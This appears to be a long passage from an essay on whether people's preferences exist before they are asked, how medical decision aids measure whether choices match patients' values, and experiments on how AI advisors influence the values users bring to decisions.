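*Preference Discovery*, an economics paper on how people find out what they like, distinguishes what practice teaches people about their circumstances from what it teaches them about their own tastes. Someone selling at auction for the first time may know exactly what the object is worth to her but ask too much because she thinks she is supposed to haggle. Someone who has never eaten an oyster has to try one to find out whether she likes it. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*,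 call the first kind institutional learning and the second value learning. They also explain that the discovered preference hypothesis appeals to economists because it attributes laboratory anomalies to errors in what people state, which leaves the standard theory of preferences intact.

Markets could correct such errors by making people lose money on them. Suppose an object is worth £5 to a woman, but she bids £7. If the price turns out to be £6, she loses £1 and will probably bid less next time. If the price is £4, she gets a bargain despite her mistake and learns nothing from it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that market experience should therefore correct mainly the bids that lead to bad trades, and leave many other mistakes uncorrected.

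Some early results favoured Plott. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put inconsistent participants through losing cycles of trades, like the "money pump" that Lichtenstein and Slovic had described. The participants soon stopped reversing their preferences, even on new pairs of bets. A later experiment by Todd Cherry and colleagues found that the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. But Loomes and colleagues note that people rarely meet such obvious money pumps outside confidence tricks. A person can also learn to avoid giving exploitable answers without learning what she wants.

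James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals became less common over repeated auctions without any money pump. Collins and James (2015) observe that the auctions replaced a pricing task people do alone with one in which several people interact. Loomes and colleagues add that reversals can decline in such auctions even if nobody has discovered a preference. The second-lowest asking price sets the market price, which is therefore lower than most sellers' own figures. If sellers drift towards the announced price, their asking prices fall, most of all for the long shot, because its large prize allowed high figures to begin with.

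To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues set the price at the middle of each group's bids. Their 175 students traded two bets, one with a 19 per cent chance of £18 and the other with an 81 per cent chance of £4, over six rounds of buying and six of selling. They then chose between the bets. The number of students whose choice contradicted their selling prices hardly changed:

| | First round | Sixth round |
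|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| All contradictions | 59 | 61 |

With buying prices, the total went from 49 to 53. The gap between buying and selling prices did shrink, and by the sixth round it was no longer statistically significant in the prices the markets set. List found the same in a field experiment, reported in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* He gave people trading experience himself, which matters because experienced traders might have been more consistent to begin with.

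A defender of Plott could reply that the students in the bets experiment never got the right kind of practice, because they learned the market price after each round but nobody played out a bet until the end of the session. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, avoided this objection by having students price an experience that followed immediately. He gave 200 students a small sample of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a sweet energy drink, and asked what payment they would require to drink 60 millilitres more. He divided them at random into markets of five or seven. In each of six rounds, those who asked for less than the market price drank the mixture and were paid the market price.

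If practice had revealed each student's own tolerance for vinegar, the average asking price should have stayed about the same from one market to another. Instead the markets moved apart. Differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in asking prices in the first round and 57 per cent in the sixth. Tufano's simplest model of what happened is

new asking price = old asking price + *k* × (last market price − old asking price),

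where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.5, a student who wanted £1 and saw a price of 60 pence would ask for 80 pence in the next round. The same student, sent to a different room, could have "discovered" a different preference. Tufano also tried to influence the opening prices with irrelevant numbers, as Ariely and colleagues had done, and found no significant effect. He suspects that his yes-or-no questions were less open to anchoring than a request to name a figure.

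The evidence on this drift is mixed. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign that people follow market prices, but a strong tendency to lower their bids after a bad outcome. In their experiments, a moderate amount of experience eliminated the usual preference reversal, but more experience produced the opposite one. This is hard to explain on Plott's view, since further practice should not make people inconsistent again once they have found out what they want.

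Practice therefore helps with some inconsistencies, but consistent behaviour after practice does not prove that the preference existed beforehand. Even economists and psychologists who doubt that preferences are stable have found it hard to give up the idea of an underlying true preference. Sugden (2024) notes in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis, although he and Amos Tversky had earlier argued that people would normally correct their departures from the standard theory if they could.

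The dispute matters less than it might seem for someone deciding whether to move to another city, because neither view gives an advisor much reason to trust her first answer. She will not make this move six times and hear the result each time, so if Plott is right, she has a preference she has had no chance to discover, and her first answer may well be wrong. On Slovic's view, she may have no preference beyond that answer.

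### Inherent preferences

We can also look outside markets for preferences that exist in advance. Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher at Stanford, had helped to establish that context affects choice, for example by showing that an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one of three. In 2008, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he argued that his field had taken this idea too far. He accepts that construction often plays an important role, but he thinks much of the evidence for it reflects the narrower problem that people find it hard to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs, and so rely on whatever comparison is at hand. A job applicant may have no idea what five extra days of holiday are worth, but still know that she would rather have them.

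According to Simonson, *inherent preferences* are among the things people bring to a decision. These are stable, lasting dispositions that may lie dormant until something activates them. His examples include the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive controller. Many people may already have been inclined to enjoy that kind of game before the controller existed, though they couldn't yet have had an opinion of the controller itself. Simonson also took an immediate liking to the pillow in his title, which he offers as a sign of a preference he already had.

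In *The Synthesis of Preference*, one of the published replies to Simonson, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) largely agreed with Simonson. They complained that researchers earn their reputations with surprising effects, often in artificial settings, and neglect the ordinary tastes that explain much of what people choose. They suggested that people have lasting dispositions towards general qualities, such as comfort or speed, and turn these into preferences for particular products when they encounter those products. For example, a child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed to like sweet food, and so will prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both.

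They also argue that many context effects presuppose such dispositions. Shops can make one laptop more popular by displaying a slightly worse version of it at the same price. This works only if customers already regard slower and heavier laptops as worse. One way to combine the two influences, which Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993, is

*V* = *v* + *θg*,

where *v* is the value an option has for a person in any context, *g* is the advantage it gets from the present context, and *θ* is how much the context counts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that moving beats staying by 2 points on *v*, while the way the chatbot presents the options gives staying an advantage of 3 points on *g*. The woman will prefer to stay if *θ* is above 2/3, and to move if it is below. Much of the argument about construction is about the size of *θ*. Her decision reveals only which option has the higher *V*, however,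 so one choice cannot separate the part she brought with her from the part the conversation added. Kivetz and colleagues concede this difficulty. They cannot tell whether Simonson's pillow awakened a dormant taste or whether something in the shop made it attractive.

James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne are less sympathetic in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They object that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that theories of construction never ruled out stable preferences. The second objection is a good one, since a person who works out her answer from the same memories in the same way will reach the same answer each time. They add that context can influence how much people enjoy something, as well as whether they expect to enjoy it. Sleeping well on the pillow would therefore not prove that Simonson had always wanted it.

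Checking whether a preference lasts doesn't help either, because a newly constructed preference can also last. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, a paper on effects like the laptop one, describes contradictory findings on whether preferences formed in one context persist beyond it, with some reports that they last for years.

Simonson makes a good case that people have tastes they have never put into words. His argument is less useful for the value-consistency test, because he argues that people have difficulty judging trade-offs, and the test needs a trade-off weight such as the woman's *w*.

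### From ready answers to basic values

Baruch Fischhoff, a decision researcher who had worked with Slovic and Lichtenstein, offered a way to accommodate all of these positions in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). He ordered them by how much people have worked out before anyone asks them.

At one end are people with *articulated values*, who have a ready answer to almost any question about what they want. The person asking only needs to put the question clearly and avoid distorting the answer. If the woman has known for years that she would never live apart from her partner, a chatbot can just ask her. Long exercises in self-exploration would waste her time and could shake her confidence in a good answer.

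At the other end, people have only *basic values*. They have settled views on a few very familiar matters and must derive everything else from broad aims. If such a person is asked to put a number on how much her career matters compared with her relationship, she will usually give one, but it may mean little. She first needs to work out what each option would involve and which of her aims it affects. Whoever asks has to help her do this, and so cannot avoid having some influence on her answer.

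Fischhoff placed people with *partial perspectives* between the two extremes. They have thought about parts of the problem and formed stable views on them, but have not combined those views. It helps them to look at the decision from several angles and see whether the answers agree. A single angle may produce a confident answer and hide a conflict they have never resolved.

An advisor can therefore err in both directions, and one person may need different treatment for different parts of the same decision. The woman could know exactly what salary she needs but have no idea how she would cope with seeing her partner only at weekends. If she answered the same kind of question about both on a form, her answers would look equally definite.

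### Two meanings of "constructed"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "constructed". Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, point out that researchers who call a preference constructed may mean that it depends on the context, or that the person calculates it while judging or choosing. They think many preferences are calculated, so the more useful question is how much calculation a person does. This varies with her goals, mental resources and experience.

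The value-consistency test still works when a person has to calculate an answer rather than recall it. Few people have memorised the product of 17 and 24, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408, and would have got 408 yesterday. Similarly, if the woman's *w* is firmly 0.6, her values favour moving even if she has never thought about this particular job. The test's second step, working out which option the person's values favour, is a calculation of this kind.

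Preferences can also depend on context for good reason. Warren and colleagues give the example of goals, which affect preferences and change with the situation. Someone can want soup on a cold day and salad on a hot one without being confused. If the woman's partner fell seriously ill, she might reasonably give the relationship more weight than she did a month earlier. The test would then only need an up-to-date record of her values.

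In many of the experiments with bets and prices, people's answers depended on something irrelevant. This is a bigger problem for the test than people working out their preferences on the spot, because it means the same advice can pass or fail depending on how someone asked.

Relevant features are sometimes hard to tell from irrelevant ones. Describing the move as the loss of a shared home could be manipulative, or it could remind the woman of something she cares about and had forgotten. Query theory, in which preferences depend on the reasons a person happens to recall first, predicts that her preference will shift in either case.

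### Stable values and shifting priorities

The test is supposed to compare advice with values, not preferences, and values appear more stable. The most widely used measures come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A recent version of his questionnaire has 57 items covering 19 values, which he arranges in a circle with compatible values, such as achievement and power, next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) conclude from earlier research that a person's overall ordering of these values usually changes only gradually, over years. Kanwal and Tran likewise place values in a layer above immediate wants and practical goals, one that persists while the others shift, but they add that values do not uniquely determine what anyone does.

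Rahman and colleagues distinguish this slow-moving ordering from a person's *value priorities*, the values active during a particular judgment. A woman who has just read about a friend's promotion will probably have achievement in mind when she thinks about her own offer, and an hour with her partner's family could bring other values to mind. Priorities respond to such cues because a recently activated idea affects how a person interprets what comes next, though the influence normally fades. In a review of 25 experiments designed to change people's reported values, the effects were small to medium. One 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later. In their own experiment, Rahman and colleagues found a brief shift after conversations with chatbots.

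This makes it hard to decide what a values record should contain. A person's slow-changing ranking of values is the better candidate for what she really values, but the priorities active when she decides better predict what she will choose. A questionnaire filled in on a quiet afternoon may describe her accurately and still miss the considerations that decide her choice a week later.

A stable ordering may also be too coarse to settle the decision. Suppose, generously, that *w* is above one half if the woman ranks her career above her relationship, and below one half if she ranks them the other way. Moving is better whenever *w* is above 4/9. If she ranks her career first, moving is therefore better, and an advisor needs to know nothing more. If she ranks her relationship first, *w* could be 0.47, which still favours moving, or 0.3, which favours staying. An advisor couldn't tell which from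 her ranking, even if she had given the same one every year for a decade.

### Where an answer is likely to exist already

Fischhoff expected ready answers on familiar matters, especially those with few consequences, which the person has experienced for herself and which do not set her aims against each other. The research on practice supports the emphasis on experience, provided that it includes feedback. In 2006 Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found that repetition alone did not reduce one well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles, but that it declined when participants saw the results of their choices. On these conditions, three decisions compare as follows:

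| | Are the options familiar? | Has there been feedback? | Is there a hard trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the usual coffee | Yes | After every cup | Rarely |
| Taking a job in another city | In part | A little, from earlier jobs and moves | Yes, between career and relationship |
| Choosing treatment in a first serious illness | Hardly | Usually none | Often, between more time and more comfort |

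Someone who has bought the same coffee every week for years has tasted the alternatives and knows which she likes. If a shopping assistant recommends a brand she has tried and disliked, she can say with some confidence that the advice does not suit her. But she may have settled only how she ranks the coffees, and have only a vague idea of how much more she would pay for one she prefers.

The job offer belongs in the middle. The woman has worked before, knows her partner well and may have moved house, so parts of the decision are familiar. She may also have decided long ago that she would never put a job before the relationship, in which case she had her answer before the offer arrived, however rare such offers are. Without such a commitment, she has to weigh two things she has probably never had to trade against each other, and earlier jobs will have taught her little about how much of one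 she would give up for the other.

People usually have fewer settled preferences about treatment for a first serious illness than about a job, and fewer about a job than about coffee. A patient may never have experienced the side effects of chemotherapy or depended on others for daily care, and she cannot try each treatment before choosing. Her condition may also alter her judgment. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which hunger and arousal changed people's patience and their attitude to risk, and pain and fear very likely do too. She may still have firm values, such as staying at home or living to meet a grandchild, and sometimes one of these is enough to rule out a treatment. A patient who has nursed a dying parent or already had a course of the same drugs may also have settled far more than her diagnosis alone would suggest.

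## Measuring whether a choice matches a person's values

Medical researchers have for decades used a form of the value-consistency test, called value concordance, to evaluate *patient decision aids*, which are leaflets, videos and websites that explain treatment options. The test is meant to show whether an aid leads people to the treatment that suits them. Often the patients have never had to make the decision before.

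Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013) explain in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* why checking whether patients get better would not show whether their choices matched their values. Patients disagree about which results are better, and results depend partly on luck, which is also a problem when researchers judge reliance by hindsight. A rare complication after surgery is a bad result, but it doesn't mean the patient was wrong to choose the operation.

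To measure concordance, researchers find out what the patient wants, record which treatment she chose or received, and calculate how well the treatment matches what she wants. Sepucha and colleagues examined 86 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 13 had measured concordance. Those 13 trials used several calculations, which can give different results for the same patient.

### Ways of calculating a match

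Six of the 13 trials used versions of a measure that Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie proposed in 2001. It combines a person's knowledge, her attitude and what she does. Suppose a pregnant woman has to decide whether to have a screening test. She answers factual questions about the test and says whether having it would be a good or a bad thing for her. The measure counts her choice as informed in only two cases:

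| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Has the test | Declines the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favourable | Informed | Not informed |
| Good | Unfavourable | Not informed | Informed |
| Poor | Either | Not informed | Not informed |

Her attitude to the test is a preference, not a value, because it ranks having this test against declining it. By measuring it, researchers avoid the difficult job of working out which option her broader values favour. They learn whether she did what she was inclined to do, which is useful if a clinic tests women routinely and some go along with it reluctantly. But they don't learn whether her inclination fits the rest of what she cares about.

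Some of the six trials were even further from comparing choices with values. They counted a choice as informed if the patient knew the facts, felt clear about her values and could name a treatment she preferred. A patient can meet all three conditions and still prefer a treatment that works against her goals. This weakens one of the field's more encouraging results, a 2011 review of eight trials which found that decision aids with an exercise about values raised the share of informed, value-based choices by about a quarter. Six of those eight trials used some version of this measure. Sepucha and colleagues point out that the result may only confirm that decision aids teach people facts and make them feel less conflicted.

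Another method uses patients' goals to predict their treatment. In trials published in 1999 and 2008, researchers asked patients about their goals and used a regression model to see how far the answers explained what the patients chose. Such a model can also give each patient an expected treatment, and her choice is concordant if it matches. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that patients considering a knee replacement rate how much they want pain relief (*r*) and how much they want to avoid surgery (*s*), both out of ten. If *p* is the probability that a patient with those ratings has the operation, the model might be

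ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + 0.5*r* − 0.5*s*.

For a patient with an *r* of 5 and an *s* of 8, *p* is 0.18 when *a* is 0, so the model predicts that she will decline the operation. But researchers estimate *a* from the choices of the patients in their study, so it will be higher in a hospital where almost everyone has the operation. If *a* is 2, the same patient has a *p* of 0.62, and having the operation counts as the choice that matches her values. The model therefore shows whether she chose as other patients with similar ratings did. If surgeons in that hospital talk most people into operations, a patient who gives in to them will seem to be following her own values.

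A simpler method is ranking, in which researchers take the consideration that a patient puts first and expect her to choose whichever treatment does best on it. *Multi-criteria decision analysis* combines all her considerations in a weighted sum, like the one for the job offer. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, built a decision aid around such a sum.

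These two rules can give opposite results. Consider an invented patient with early lung cancer who has to choose between surgery and radiotherapy:

| | Importance to her | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the treatment has worked | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Few side effects | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Quick return to daily life | 8 | 3 | 8 |

She cares most about certainty, so surgery is the choice that matches her values under the ranking rule. Radiotherapy has the higher weighted average, 7.3 compared with 5.5 for surgery, because the other two considerations together outweigh certainty. If she chooses radiotherapy, she has acted against her values under the ranking rule but in line with them under the weighted-average rule, even though both rules use the same answers from her.

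The weighted sum makes better use of the patient's answers, but it depends on more assumptions. It treats her ratings as exact, so a 9 counts for nine-eighths as much as an 8. It also assumes that a gain on one consideration can always make up for a loss on another, which is false for a patient who would refuse any treatment that might leave her dependent on others.

### When patients rate everything as important

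Most of these calculations need a statement of the patient's values, and an easy way to get one is to ask her to rate how important various things are to her. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* (Howard, Bansback and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such ratings predict which treatment people want. The study surveyed 810 patients aged 50 and over in 20 Canadian family practices. The patients rated, from 1 to 10, nine considerations about medical care near the end of life. They then chose one of five levels of treatment, ranging from every possible measure, including resuscitation, to comfort care only.

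Many ratings were at or near the top of the scale. The median was 10 for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible, for having more time with family, and for not having one's death prolonged. The median for living as long as possible was 8 according to the table of results, although the discussion gives it as 10.

Howard and colleagues found a very slight positive correlation (0.08) between how much patients cared about living as long as possible and how much they cared about comfort. They had expected a negative correlation, since aggressive treatment often causes suffering. The importance of a long life was also almost unrelated to the importance of avoiding machines and tubes (0.02). Of the 24 such correlations whose direction the researchers had predicted, 14 were statistically significant in the expected direction, but 11 of those were too weak to matter much.

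The ratings were little better at predicting the treatment patients preferred. The researchers measured the association with Kendall's τ-b, which runs from −1 to 1. Leaving ties aside, it equals

*C* − (1 − *C*),

where *C* is the probability that, of two patients, the one who gives a consideration the higher rating also chooses the higher level on the treatment scale. A value of 0 means that the rating is no help at all. Ignoring signs, the results were between 0.03 and 0.13. Even at 0.13, *C* is only 0.565, so someone who used the ratings to guess which of two patients wanted less treatment would be right about 56 or 57 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. When the researchers merged the three middle treatment options, the values rose to between 0.11 and 0.29, and 0.29 corresponds to about 64 or 65 correct guesses.

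The increase suggests that the treatment options were part of the problem. Patients may not have understood, for example, how using machines for a short time differs from having full medical care without a breathing machine. They were also mostly well, with an average age of 66, and were imagining a future illness.

Patients can rate both a long life and comfort at 10 without being confused, because most people would like both. Howard and colleagues conclude that patients may not recognise that they might have to trade one aim against another, but the survey did not ask about trade-offs. Many of these patients may have had only what Fischhoff called partial perspectives.

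If researchers turn importance ratings into trade-off weights anyway, small differences can decide the result. Suppose the woman with the job offer rates her relationship 10 and her career 9. Dividing her career rating by the total gives a *w* of 9/19, or 0.47, which favours moving. If she rates her career 7, *w* is 7/17, or 0.41, which favours staying. At 8, *w* is 4/9 and the two options tie. A person's answer on a ten-point scale is probably not precise enough to settle the choice.

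### Exercises that clarify values

Because simple ratings work so badly, many decision aids include an explicit *values clarification method*, an exercise that makes patients think harder about what they want. A patient might divide 100 points among the considerations, list pros and cons, or choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments. In a *time trade-off*, she says how many years of life she would give up to live the rest in full health.

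Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed the randomised trials of these methods. From 30,648 records, they found 33 articles that tested 43 methods. Only 11 of the trials measured how many people made choices that conflicted with their stated values. On average, these mismatches were 4 percentage points less common among people who had used one of the methods (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6 points). So about 25 people would have to use a method for one of them to avoid a mismatch.

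The exercises also reduced *decisional conflict*, a questionnaire measure of how uncertain, uninformed or unclear people feel about a decision. The reduction across 14 trials was 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly three points on the 100-point scale if the standard deviation is about 14, as it was in a later trial.

Both effects are small, and neither was measured mainly in patients who had a decision to make. Eighteen of the 43 methods had been tested on hypothetical decisions, and Witteman and colleagues say that hypothetical studies with fairly similar participants heavily influenced their main findings. Some trials also did not measure knowledge. A person's choice can match values that rest on a misunderstanding of the treatment, and counting mismatches would not reveal this.

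Trials of open discussion did not show strong results, although some researchers think an unhurried conversation with a doctor would help people more than any form. In one trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussion improved communication about future care but increased distress and had no effect on decisional conflict. The exercises that produced the most concordant choices used multi-criteria decision analysis, which usually shows people how well each option fits what they have said.

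### A trial in which better matches did not feel clearer

In *conjoint analysis*, people judge whole options instead of rating considerations separately, and a computer infers from their judgments how much weight they give each consideration. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested this on 282 Dutch adults who had, or once had, a cancer other than lung cancer. Participants imagined that they had early-stage lung cancer and could choose between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, which offered about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group then stated a preference without doing an exercise, another first ranked six features of treatment by importance, and the third first did the conjoint exercise.

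People in the conjoint group saw 12 pairs of imaginary treatments. One treatment might have several severe side effects but a high certainty of success, and the other almost no side effects but a low certainty of success. People used a nine-point scale to show which they preferred and how strongly, and the computer chose later pairs using their earlier answers. At the end, it showed them which features mattered most to them, but not which real treatment their preferences favoured.

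The researchers mainly tested whether the exercise would make people feel clearer about their values and less conflicted, and it did neither. Average clarity was 81 out of 100 in the conjoint group, 85 in the ranking group and 82 in the group that did no exercise. With scores already that high, there was little room for improvement. Decisional conflict was slightly but not significantly higher in the conjoint group.

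The conjoint group had more concordant preferences. The odds of a match in the no-exercise group were 0.42 times those in the conjoint group. If, for example, 70 per cent of the conjoint group had matched, about 50 per cent of the no-exercise group would have. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that concordance may have been a better sign of clear values than people's own feeling of clarity, because reading about the options could make anyone feel that they knew what they wanted.

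One reason for caution is that the researchers had not planned to measure concordance and devised the measure after collecting the data. Another is that they derived the expected treatment differently in different groups. For the ranking and no-exercise groups, they used the feature that a person ranked first, or the one ranked second if good chances of survival came first. For the conjoint group, they used the feature with the highest value in the computer's estimate. The different rules could therefore explain part of the difference between groups. The example of the invented lung cancer patient showed that changing the rule can reverse the verdict even if the person's answers stay the same.

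The task order also varied, with people in the no-exercise group ranking the features only after stating a preference. This probably didn't produce the result, because a coherence shift towards the treatment they already favoured would have made that group look more concordant, not less.

The conjoint exercise also closely resembled the final question. Each pair showed two imaginary, unlabeled treatments, with the one on the left standing for radiotherapy and the one on the right for surgery. People compared 12 of these pairs and then said whether they preferred radiotherapy or surgery. If their answers agreed, they may have understood their own values better, or they may only have answered similar questions in a similar way.

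The exercise also seems to have changed which treatment people wanted. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average preference was 5.0 in the conjoint group and 6.3 in the no-exercise group. The article describes the conjoint group as more in favour of radiotherapy, but its scale implies a shift towards surgery. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have made the greater certainty of surgery more apparent, at least to people who were less comfortable with numbers. If so, the exercise informed these people as well as measuring their preferences, and it would be difficult to say whether the new preference was closer to what they had valued all along.

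### Matching decisions and matching reasons

The experiment by Park and colleagues applied similar scoring to AI advice. It assigned each participant the option that went with her higher-scoring value. The size of the difference did not matter, as in the simplest ranking rule. For the third of participants whose values were most evenly balanced, the gap averaged less than about one point on a six-point scale across the eight dilemmas. A gap that small could easily reverse if they filled in the questionnaire again.

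Medical measures of concordance look only at the decision. Park and colleagues distinguish whether an advisor recommends the option that a person's values favour from whether it argues from those values. Consider the dilemma between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation, and a participant with a higher score for benevolence:

| Recommendation | Argument | How often participants chose this type of advisor |
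|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending oneself | 40% |
| Go to the party | Being there shows that one cares | 31% |
| Go to the party | Going shows competence and improves one's reputation | 29% |

The percentages are for all eight dilemmas. A measure of concordance would score the two advisors that recommend the party as equally good for this participant, even though one of them appeals to a value she ranks lower. Participants did not distinguish much between these two types of advisor either, and the gap between 31 and 29 per cent could easily be due to chance.

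The argument for staying at home is a bigger problem for measurement, because it uses the participant's own leading value to support the option scored as contrary to it. The researchers checked that such arguments could be understood. People who did not know what each reply was meant to convey had to identify both its recommendation and its underlying value at least 85 per cent of the time. As with the parent choosing between a promotion and time with the children, the participant's value can support either option. Medical decisions can be just as ambiguous. A patient who puts her family first may want more chemotherapy to have longer with them, or less chemotherapy to spare them from watching her suffer through it.

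This happened even in the few dilemmas the researchers kept after filtering. Most everyday dilemmas are less clear-cut. Of the original 200, one language model classified only 57 as setting fundamentally opposed values against each other, and another classified 49 that way. The rest mostly involved more compatible values, such as care for one person and the security of a family. A questionnaire will usually provide even less guidance on those.

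Later in the experiment, participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology, dividing a charitable donation or screening job candidates, and could refuse to use any of them. They refused in 12 per cent of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, in 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and in 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The figures for consulting and acting are the easiest to compare because they come from the same six tasks, whereas drafting involved different situations.

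The choices were hypothetical, and participants did not see how the advisors would handle the new tasks. Still, they often refused to let any advisor act, even though one of the three had consistently matched both their measured values and the option derived from them, so a good concordance score doesn't give an advisor permission to decide. The earlier preference for the advisor that argued from a participant's values but recommended the opposite option faded, and no type of advisor was reliably the favourite for the new tasks. In an exploratory analysis, the participants with the strongest differences between their values were the most likely to refuse help with drafting (41 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of those whose values were most evenly balanced). The people whose values are easiest to match may therefore be among the least interested in having an AI system match them.

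### When the exercise supplies the yardstick

In their review, Witteman and colleagues write that the advantage of multi-criteria decision analysis may reflect "similarities between the process and the outcome". In the exercise, people weight the criteria and are shown the option calculated to fit those weights best. Researchers then count a choice as concordant if it fits the same weights. People who accept the calculated option will therefore do well even if the weights poorly describe what they care about.

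The decision aid designed by Bansback and colleagues takes this further:

1. Before reading about the treatments in detail, the patient moves a set of linked sliders to divide 100 points among the considerations.
2. The program presents information about the considerations in order of their weight, and the patient rates the options on each.
3. A summary page puts the considerations with the most weight at the top, in the widest rows.
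4. The program adds up the weighted scores and selects the best option in advance, though the patient can choose another or go back and change her weights.

Information has to come in some order, and the order can influence people. In one study, women at high risk of breast cancer thought more favourably of a preventive drug if they learned about its risks before its benefits. The designers therefore had a good reason to arrange the information around the patient's priorities, which seems fairer than using their own. But if she has only just made up the weight she enters on the sliders, the rest of the program directs her attention to whatever supports that weight.

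Suppose the woman with the job offer used a program like this. If she gives her career 50 of the 100 points, *w* is 0.5 and the program preselects moving. If she does the exercise after dinner with her partner's family, she might give her career only 40 points, and the program would preselect staying. Her choice is concordant both times as long as she accepts the program's suggestion. Someone who looked only at the concordance scores would think the program had worked perfectly both times, even though it led her to opposite decisions.

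Other trials in the 2021 review show that the exercise can influence the values people report. In a trial published in 2013, Michael Pignone and colleagues compared several methods with men deciding whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Rating and ranking increased the importance men gave to the risk of dying, while a series of choices between imaginary screening options slightly reduced the number who considered it most important. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened. A man whose intention stayed the same could therefore pass a test of concordance after one exercise and fail it after the other.

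Some of the 4-point reduction in mismatched choices may still be a real improvement. Thinking about trade-offs may help people notice that they were about to choose a treatment for reasons they don't find important. But choices would also match stated values more often if the exercise had changed people's stated values to fit a choice they would have made anyway, or had changed both the values and the choice together. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need evidence about the decision from outside the exercise.

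One possible measure is later regret, which Witteman and colleagues recommend that trials record. So far, exercises have reduced regret in two trials on early prostate cancer but not in one on abnormal uterine bleeding. In one of the prostate cancer trials, the reduction appeared only a year after the decision had taken effect, by which time the patients had lived with the treatment and might have come to want different things.

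## What AI advisors do to the values people bring

A chatbot can influence people in many more ways than a decision aid with sliders, whose designers can list its few possible influences in advance. If the woman with the job offer asks a chatbot for help, it may question her about what she wants, raise considerations she hadn't thought of, describe the move as a gain or a loss, recommend an answer, and write the email accepting the job. Any of these could affect her trade-off weight *w* while she is still working it out. Researchers have tested most of them, usually one at a time and in short experiments, and the results range from clear effects to none.

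### Questions before the answer

AI assistants increasingly ask users about their preferences before answering. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how these questions affect what people do with the answer. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could decide whether they would rather install it themselves.

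Half of the participants got an answer straight away. The other half first answered questions about two of the three open preferences, choosing each time between two options with a benefit and a drawback, and the assistant's answer then followed their choices. In both groups, two of the three answers a participant received broke one of the fixed requirements. Participants could accept an answer unchanged or ask for changes:

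| Accepted unchanged | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also spent less time reading the answer, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They felt better understood by the assistant and more satisfied with it, but did not trust it more in general.

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable. When the assistant asked questions first, its answers suited what people had just said they wanted, while the other group's answers followed preferences that the researchers had picked at random. But people were also worse at spotting errors in the parts they had been asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of the answers with an error in one of those parts, and 43 per cent of those with an error in the part they had not been asked about. They named the error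 in 23 per cent of the first group of answers and 37 per cent of the second.

Anyone could check these errors, since an installation date two weeks away misses a one-week deadline. It is much harder to see when an advisor misjudges how much someone values one thing over another. If a chatbot asks the woman whether she cares more about her prospects or her evenings at home, she may well make up an answer on the spot, and the recommendation will then repeat it to her as her own priority. Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether answering questions changes what people want, but their results suggest that she would check the advice less closely on the point the chatbot had asked her about.

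### Raising considerations without recommending anything

A cautious designer might instruct a chatbot to help people think and leave the decision to them. Rahman and colleagues tested whether such a chatbot still shifts people's momentary value priorities. Their preregistered experiment included 200 US adults.

Each participant read three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time, and wrote advice to the person concerned. One closely resembles the case of the woman with the job offer, since it involves a better-paid job in another city and a partner who likes the city where they live. The others concern an 18-year-old whose stepfather wants him to study law, and a young man who is about to move out of a home where he looks after a younger sibling. In all three, personal interests conflict with ties to other people.

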